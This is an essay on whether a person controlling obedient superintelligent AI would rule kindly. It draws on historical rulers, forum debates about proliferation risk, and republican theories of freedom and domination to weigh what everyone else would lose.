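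Steven Hoch's *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986) uses the records of an estate in Tambov province that belonged to the wealthy Gagarin family. The serfs there ate fairly well, yet over two years in the 1820s the managers flogged most of the adult men to make them work. This supports Herd, since machines don't have to be punished to make them work.

Varvara Turgeneva, the mother of the novelist Ivan Turgenev, fits his account less well. She had a miserable youth with an abusive stepfather, then inherited thousands of serfs in her twenties. Decades of wealth and nearly unquestioned authority did not make her gentle, and she punished servants for trivial offenses. Her son drew on her household for "Mumu", a story in which nobody is sadistic. A landowner orders her servants to get rid of a dog because its barking keeps her awake, and the dog's owner, a deaf and mute serf who loves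 nothing else, drowns it himself.

So most of the cruelty probably served a purpose, as Herd says, but often a very small one. Fear also led to some good. In 1856 Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below, and he freed the serfs five years later. A holder with an obedient army would never have to weigh the risk of revolt.

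### Safety from enemies and safety from embarrassment

Every ruler so far could lose power, and many expected their enemies to torture or kill them and their families if they lost it. None could escape old age. A holder whose superintelligence protected him and kept him healthy might face none of these dangers. Herd thinks he would not need the habits of suspicion and aggression that people learn in power struggles.

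But another reader pointed out that many people today are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A holder with the same worry might control what people read and believe so that they kept admiring him. Herd agreed that this motive would remain, but thought it much weaker than the fear of torture. He also thought it could do good, because the simplest way to be admired is to make people's lives better. He admitted that a holder could have his AI make everyone adore him, but expected forced adoration to lose its appeal. Nero's enjoyment of the prizes the Greeks sent him may not be evidence against this, because he seems not to have realised why they sent them.

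Most of the student leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments took extra money when nobody could punish them, which also counts against the idea that people behave better when they are safe. Herd could reply that the students still had a use for the money, which someone with secure and absolute power wouldn't, and that an hour is too short for anyone to grow.

A holder could also remain ignorant by asking his AI to flatter him. Herd thinks the sort of person who seizes control would see such a request as weakness. But he concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this would lead them to ask for flattery.

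The holder might have rivals too. Herd focuses on a single holder because he expects whoever is ahead to sabotage the others, but he finds it fairly plausible that the United States and China would advance side by side, each deterred by the other's nuclear weapons. Neither would then be secure, and by Herd's account the competition would make their leaders worse. cousin_it thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth, so the winners would be those who cared least about ordinary people. Herd replies that nobody can keep building weapons forever without using them, so he expects the intense phase of competition to be short.

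### Two boys who became monarchs at five

Monarchs who inherited a settled throne are probably the closest historical match for someone whose power is secure. In an earlier discussion, Herd said he had looked at some of them and found "a disturbing number" callous, usually because the people around them kept them interested in the concerns of a small elite. He also found many good ones. He began an essay on the subject but abandoned it because writing it made him less certain.

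Louis XV became king of France in 1715 and Pedro II became emperor of Brazil in 1831, both at the age of five. When Louis was eleven, according to the memoirist Saint-Simon, his governor pointed to a crowd outside the palace and told him that all those people belonged to him. Pedro's guardian told the boy's teachers to make him understand that a monarch is a man like any other.

Louis XV reigned for 59 years, and no rival came close to taking his throne. In 1739, during a food shortage, the Duke of Orléans reportedly put a loaf made of ferns in front of him and told him his subjects were eating this. His ministers did buy grain abroad, and he later tried to tax the nobles and clergy, though he gave way when the clergy resisted. But he was famously bored, and he left much of the governing to others. For years his servants kept a succession of young women, mostly poor and some in their mid-teens,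 in a house in the town of Versailles for him to sleep with. By 1774 he was so unpopular that his household took his body for burial at night.

Pedro lived modestly and kept the same allowance for nearly fifty years while the state's income grew several times over. He let newspapers ridicule him, and he wrote in his diary that he would rather have been a president or a minister. In 1840 he freed the slaves he had inherited. But the crown kept using state-owned slaves until 1871, and Brazil kept slavery until 1888, longer than any other country in the Americas. He also insisted on fighting Paraguay until its ruler was gone, and the war killed somewhere between a tenth and two-thirds of Paraguay's population. When the army overthrew him in 1889, he did not resist.

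Pedro's reign supports Herd in one respect. He disliked slavery but moved slowly against it, largely because he needed the support of the planters who dominated parliament. A well-meaning ruler who didn't need anyone's support could have freed every slave at once.

Both monarchs were secure, though, and security didn't make Louis a good king. Herd thinks people grow when they hear criticism from a position of safety and have honest advisers. Pedro's guardian, a parliament and a free press gave him something like this, but a holder of absolute power would have to choose it for himself. Two monarchs picked for contrast can't show how common each kind of ruler is.

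### The holder as a three-year-old

Another reader doubted that comfort improves anyone. People often try to become better because something has gone wrong in their lives, and many try entertainment and shopping first. A superintelligence could supply far better distractions, so a holder of such power might never start working on himself.

The reader asked Herd to imagine that the holder is three years old. The child gets whatever he asks for, and he faces difficulty or matures intellectually only if he asks to. He probably wouldn't grow up to be the best version of himself, or even a fairly good one. The result would depend on his whims. The reader thought it equally unclear where an adult with unlimited power would end up.

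Unlike a three-year-old, an adult has already grown up among people who sometimes said no. He can remember losing an argument and later being glad he lost, and he might know to ask for disagreement again. But adults also stop learning where nobody contradicts them. The comparison to a three-year-old fits a holder's children much better, because they might have obedient AI from the start.

In his reply, Herd wrote that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's existing values, applied with enough power and intelligence, would produce good results. He thereby conceded, perhaps unintentionally, that a holder need not become a better person. This makes the claim that power purifies unnecessary to his case, which then rests on the argument that slight goodwill is enough when being generous requires giving up little. That argument may be right, but it doesn't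 apply to a holder who starts out without goodwill.

### The request that settles everything

Herd argues that holders wouldn't freeze their values, because committing to a fixed path would mean giving up freedom and few people could keep up a grudge for centuries. He expects most people who reflected for long enough to end up caring about everyone's welfare and freedom, while keeping a lot for their own projects. The reader who proposed the three-year-old holder thought Herd was assuming that other people's minds work like his own.

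The argument relies on the holder having plenty of time. Suppose that on any given day he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking his AI for serious help in becoming a better person. The chance that he has asked is about two-thirds after thirty years and 97% after a century. But other requests could permanently prevent him from asking. He might tell the AI never to raise his faults again, or have it alter his brain so that he never feels doubt. If he is equally likely to make such a request on any given day, the chance that he asks for help first is at most a half, however long he lives. If he is three times as likely to, it is at most a quarter.

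A well-designed obedient AI might prevent some of this. In a related discussion, one LessWrong writer argued that such an AI wouldn't carry out an irreversible request if the holder would object to the consequences once he understood them. Another replied that some holders would already fully understand them. He said he wouldn't ask a superintelligence to look for arguments against his deepest value, human flourishing, and would tell it to shut up if it offered to. A well-meaning holder with a much worse idea of what was good might do the same.

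The same two writers disagreed about whether companions would improve a holder. The first thought that people want companions who are truly their equals, and that it becomes easier to care about people as you learn more about them. The other replied that a holder could choose his companions, and that a racist who spent a thousand years among racist friends wouldn't learn to care about everybody. *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power would probably leave fewer value systems among the people who shape the future, and that a variety of values plausibly improves reflection. A holder could easily remove that variety without noticing the loss.

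Even if Herd is right about the long run, people would have to live through the transition. cousin_it gives the example of a well-meaning holder who imposes conversion therapy on gay people. If he changed his mind after eighty years, it would be too late for almost everyone he had harmed. Herd accepts that the transition could be rough, but he is mainly asking about the eventual outcome.

### One holder or many

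Herd also thinks one holder would be safer than many, partly because he expects security to improve holders and competition to make them worse, and partly because he fears what people could do with powerful AI if it spread widely. He would be undecided if there were no danger of AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own, a danger he thinks grows as more people race to build them. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) he predicted that if developers learned to build AI that obeys people and nobody stopped it from spreading, more and more people would control systems able to improve themselves, until one of them caused a disaster. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* (2024) he expected governments to take control before then. He called widespread AI with human-level general abilities an even larger risk, while admitting that power seems to select for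 sociopaths.

Suppose a million people have AI that could design a catastrophic weapon, and ten of them want to use one. If defences have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With a 90% chance of stopping each, it is about 65%. New attackers would also appear every year.

cousin_it replies that defences would spread too. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus that a terrorist made in a basement, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the intelligence agencies would have better AI than any lone hacker. Large weapons such as nuclear bombs would be easier to detect. He therefore expects mass destruction to stay out of reach for individuals, who would use their AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful.

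Herd answers that this would have to hold for every kind of weapon anyone ever invents. Speed would matter as well. If 100 people were infected with a virus and the number doubled every four days, about 100,000 would have it after forty days and over 100 million after eighty. A cure might come in time in the first month but would be too late by the third. Preventing attacks instead would require watching everyone who owned a powerful computer, and Herd thinks the watchers would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid.

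cousin_it also appeals to history. India had regular famines under British rule, and he says they stopped when it became independent. That is nearly right. India has had serious food crises since 1947, but nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people. However, Indians gained a vote and a government that answered to them, and nobody gained the ability to build a plague. Spreading political control over AI is different from giving everyone an AI of their own. One reader of the debate suggested a single powerful system that everyone could use, which refused to help with weapons and whose limits people set democratically.

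A reader who replied to *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* imagined an intermediate arrangement with perhaps a hundred holders, in which most governments and a few companies would each have a powerful AI. In this scenario, any one of them could destroy everything, but the other 99 would stop it. They would also know enough about one another's strength to predict who would win a war, so they would mostly avoid fighting.

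If each holder had a 5% chance of being horrible, a single holder would mean a 5% chance that everyone lived under a horrible ruler. With a hundred holders and equal territories, there would almost certainly be some horrible rulers, about five on average, and about 5% of people would live under them. The expected number of victims is the same, but with a hundred holders some people might escape to a better territory, and the survivors of a terrible regime could eventually get help from outside. However, the holders might go to war, and competition might make them worse. People who most fear permanent tyranny will tend to prefer a hundred holders, and people who most fear a war that kills everyone will tend to prefer one.

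Herd does not think a single holder would be safe. He would prefer a small group whose members couldn't gain by fighting one another, ideally taking direction from the public. For AI that can't yet invent such weapons or improve itself, he thinks wide access probably makes the world safer. He and cousin_it agree that it would be better to build a superintelligence that acts on good values instead of anyone's orders, or not to build one at all. Herd defends the single holder as a practical compromise because he thinks the likely alternative, on the current path, is that a moderate number of people will get obedient superintelligence.

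## What the excluded lose even when the holders are generous

Suppose Herd is right, and a holder with ordinary goodwill would treat people well for as long as he lived. Everyone would have food, medicine and a comfortable home, and nobody would go to prison for criticising him. Some philosophers think these people would still have lost their freedom.

### The kindly master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic. The Romans considered a slave unfree even if a kind master let him spend every day as he pleased, because he could do so only while the master allowed it. Pettit says one person dominates another when he can interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not he ever does. He might remove an option, attach a penalty to it or lie about it. Pettit's modern examples include an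 employer who can fire people whenever he likes.

Applied to a holder of obedient AI, the argument has four premises:

1. People are unfree in a choice if someone else can interfere in it at will.
2. A kind person can still interfere, because nothing stops him from changing his mind.
3. A free person needs protection from such interference in the most important choices, such as what to say, whom to meet and where to live.
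4. A holder who controlled most wealth and force could interfere in all these choices, and only his own will would hold him back.

If all four are true, everyone else would be unfree, however kind the holder was.

The third premise doesn't require complete protection. Pettit thinks people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. Someone can pass this test even with a much richer neighbor.

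Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes being in someone's power from the possibility that someone will gain power over you. That possibility should worry people only to the extent that it is likely. People in democracies now face it with AI. If a holder did gain control of AI, they would be in his power even if he was very unlikely to use it.

### Critics who look at what happens to people

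Several philosophers reject the first premise because they don't think an unused power makes anyone unfree. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) reports that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the kind master's slave is unfree because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped being submissive. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson also go by probability. They give the example of a city that forbids people to paint their houses white, and say the owners should worry about the ban to the extent that the city is likely to enforce it.

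On this view, a holder would leave everyone's freedom intact only if he were certain, or very nearly certain, to stay kind. If he had a 1% chance each year of turning against people, he would have about a 40% chance of doing so within fifty years.

Goldwater argues that even a kind master interferes with his slave. A prison wall restricts an inmate who never touches it, and a law restricts people who never break it. Owning a slave restricts the slave in the same way. This argument applies better to a holder who has laid down rules, such as a ban on building rival AI, than to one who has forbidden nothing.

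Other critics care only about how well people's lives go. They could point out that, according to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. A poor farmer in Malawi who began receiving $40,000 a year from a kind holder would probably gain far more than he lost. Pettit can accept this, since he allows that freedom isn't the only value, but he would still deny that the money had made the farmer free.

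### Whether everyone is already dominated

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard of freedom, which requires not depending on other people's goodwill. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. If one is hostile and the others are kind, the slave depends on the kind ones not joining in. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill. Simpson argues that everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, because some group of them could always gang up on that person.

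Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group can't interfere with someone until its members share a wish to do so, know that they share it and have a plan. A woman who jogs through a park is not in the power of every pair of neighbours who could attack her, because normally no two of them know that they share a wish to do so. But the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could dominate a Black customer without saying anything, because they all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would support the demand.

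A holder with obedient AI doesn't need his neighbours' cooperation. So even if Simpson is right that everyone is always exposed to a possible conspiracy, being exposed to one person's change of mind is much worse.

Simpson's argument is a bigger problem for republicans who want an elected government to control the AI. He points out that Pettit relies on the people's readiness to resist the state to keep it from dominating them. Lovett and Pettit agree that citizens control a government partly through elections and courts and partly through their ability to resist if it ignores both. If a government's machines could defeat any resistance, by Pettit's own standard it would dominate its citizens even if it obeyed every law. Republicans would have to insist that no single office could command the machines.

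### Recourse when the holder is wrong

People who don't care about domination in itself may still care about four things they would lose under a holder: recourse when he makes a mistake, bargaining power, the chance to rise, and a say in where society goes.

The best-known evidence about recourse comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He thought elections give rulers a reason to prevent famine, and a free press warns them when one is coming. Prevention is usually affordable because famines rarely affect more than a tenth of the population, mostly poor people. Sen estimated that replacing all their income would take about 3% of national income.

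Amartya Sen's main example of failure was Bengal in 1943, under British rule. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981) he calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, though other historians think the harvest was much worse. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay, while the government supplied Calcutta with subsidised food. The Famine Codes, dating from the 1880s, told officials to open relief works once they declared a famine, but the Bengal government never declared one. Newspapers held back until August, when the *Statesman* printed photographs of the dying. By contrast, when drought ruined crops in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, independent India employed almost five million people on public works and avoided a famine on that scale.

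Critics have found several weaknesses in this comparison. Bengal had an elected provincial government in 1943, although most adults couldn't vote and a British governor could overrule it. India also had no major famine between 1908 and 1943, under colonial rule. After independence, India had more grain and more foreign help, including millions of tons of American wheat during the Bihar drought of 1966–67. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna found that deaths had risen in Maharashtra too. Olivier Rubin's *Democracy and Famine* (2011) discusses Malawi, where hunger killed at least several hundred people under an elected government in 2002.

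Sen never claimed that democracy prevents ordinary hunger. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's death rate in normal years was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its great famine. Elections and newspapers therefore seem to protect people well, though not perfectly, from sudden, visible disasters, but much less well from slow ones.

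A generous holder would already want to prevent a famine, and his AI could warn him of one, so he might need voters and newspapers less than the rulers Sen studied did. But the authorities in Bengal put the war and Calcutta first, and starving villagers had no way to make them reconsider. A kind and well-informed holder could make the same sort of mistake, and he would be least likely to correct it if, like the planners of the Sutherland clearances, he didn't consider it a mistake.

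### Bargaining, rising and having a say

Bargaining power lets people affect a decision before anyone makes it. If an airport wants to build a runway where forty houses stand, the owners can hold out for more money, and their neighbours can delay the work in court. If one holder had all the power, they could only ask. A generous holder might offer the owners twice what the houses were worth, but one owner might want to stay near her sister, and another near his son's grave. People who can bargain don't have to convince anyone that they are right to want such things.

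If AI did all the exceptional work, people who started without capital could hardly ever reach a position from which they could change how society was run, even if the holders kept everyone comfortable. People could still win admiration for what they did, since millions still follow human chess champions decades after computers overtook them. Few people rise very far even now. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that about 7.5% of American children from the poorest fifth of families reached the richest fifth as adults. But losing the chance to rise would also affect people who would never have risen themselves. When the crofters sent one of their own to Parliament in 1886, those who stayed at home gained a representative who knew how they lived.

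The excluded would also lose their say in where society goes. Each would lose little influence, since one voter among 150 million has almost none, but the holder would have all of it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, argues that if everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, nobody can complain that it puts them beneath someone else. The excluded would no longer have that equal opportunity. The holder could decide alone whether people settled other planets or created digital minds, and later generations might be unable to reverse his decisions.

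Kolodny objects to such power because it makes some people inferior to others, a narrower complaint than Pettit's. As Pettit reads him, a powerful person can remove the inferiority by refusing to use or welcome his power. Pettit thinks this is too lenient on the powerful. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, Torvald's complete goodwill would solve it, and nobody would have to change the law.

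### Whether extreme wealth harms the holders too

The holders might also lose something. In *Limitarianism* (2024) the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues that nobody should have more than about ten million pounds, euros or dollars. Most of her case concerns the damage extreme wealth does to democracy and the good the money could do elsewhere, but she also thinks the very rich would be better off with less. They can't tell whether friends like them or their money, and their children may grow up with little purpose. She relies partly on reports from therapists who treat rich people.

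If everyone around a holder lived on his generosity, he would have trouble finding out which of them would have stayed without it. The managers in Kipnis's experiment had a mild version of this problem.

However, therapists mostly see rich people who are unhappy. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. In a 2018 survey of more than 4,000 millionaires, Grant Donnelly and colleagues found that those with around ten million dollars or more were slightly happier than those with less. People who had earned their wealth were also happier than those who had inherited or married into it, which partly supports Robeyns's point about the children.

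Even if Robeyns is right that extreme wealth harms the rich, critics can reply that this gives them a reason to give their money away but doesn't give the state a reason to take it. That reply is much weaker if the wealth also harms other people. Her argument may still matter for AI, because a holder who believed it would have a selfish reason to give up some control.

### An income for life that the holder can end

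A holder might pay every adult in the world $40,000 a year for life. Even if he had never stopped anyone's payments, he could do so at any moment.

A retired bus driver wants to publish an article against the holder's plan to clear a forest. Publishing it is worth $1,000 to her. Over the thirty years she expects to live, she would lose $1.2 million if he cut off her income. She will therefore keep quiet if she thinks the chance of his ending her income over the article is more than 1 in 1,200. He need not threaten her, or even know that she exists. Critics who care only about what happens should count this as a harm, because she has given up something she wanted.

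It is less clear whether a generous holder dominates the person he pays. For Pettit, an offer that someone can refuse adds an option and takes nothing away. Lovett and Pettit say that a worker may have reason to defer to someone with the deciding vote on her pay rise without being dominated. But Pettit thinks an employer dominates a worker if he can fire her for what she says. Which case the holder's payments resemble probably depends on what the recipient would have without them. If she had a job or a farm, losing the payments would be like missing a rise. If machines did all the work and the holder owned the land, it would be worse than being fired, because she couldn't look for another employer. Pettit wants the law to provide for people when new technology makes their skills useless, partly so that nobody can take advantage of their need.

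Now suppose a law that the holder can't change guarantees the same $40,000. Such guarantees can be weaker than they look. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, under a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could at least vote on his successor. The Famine Codes were weaker still, because they let officials decide when to apply them. If the holder commanded the police and the army, the law would protect the income only if someone else could enforce it against him.

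Proof that the holder would always stay kind would help in a different way from a guarantee.

| What people would have | He might end the income | He can, but certainly never will | The law protects it and others can enforce the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from fear of losing it | No | Yes, if they believe the proof | Mostly |
| Recourse when he is wrong about other things | No | No | Only if the courts can overrule him on those too |
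| Bargaining power | No | No | Some, because they can refuse his conditions |
| A chance to rise | Hardly any | Hardly any | Slightly more, if they can save and invest |
| A say in where society goes | No | No | Only if they can also vote on it |

If it were proven that the holder would stay kind, the bus driver would therefore no longer have a reason to stay silent. That proof would satisfy Goodin and Jackson. It would also satisfy people who care only about welfare, though they would still worry about his honest mistakes. But neither the proof nor the guaranteed income would let her stop him from clearing the forest. For that she would need a vote he had to respect or a court that could overrule him, however kind he was, because they might still disagree about the forest.
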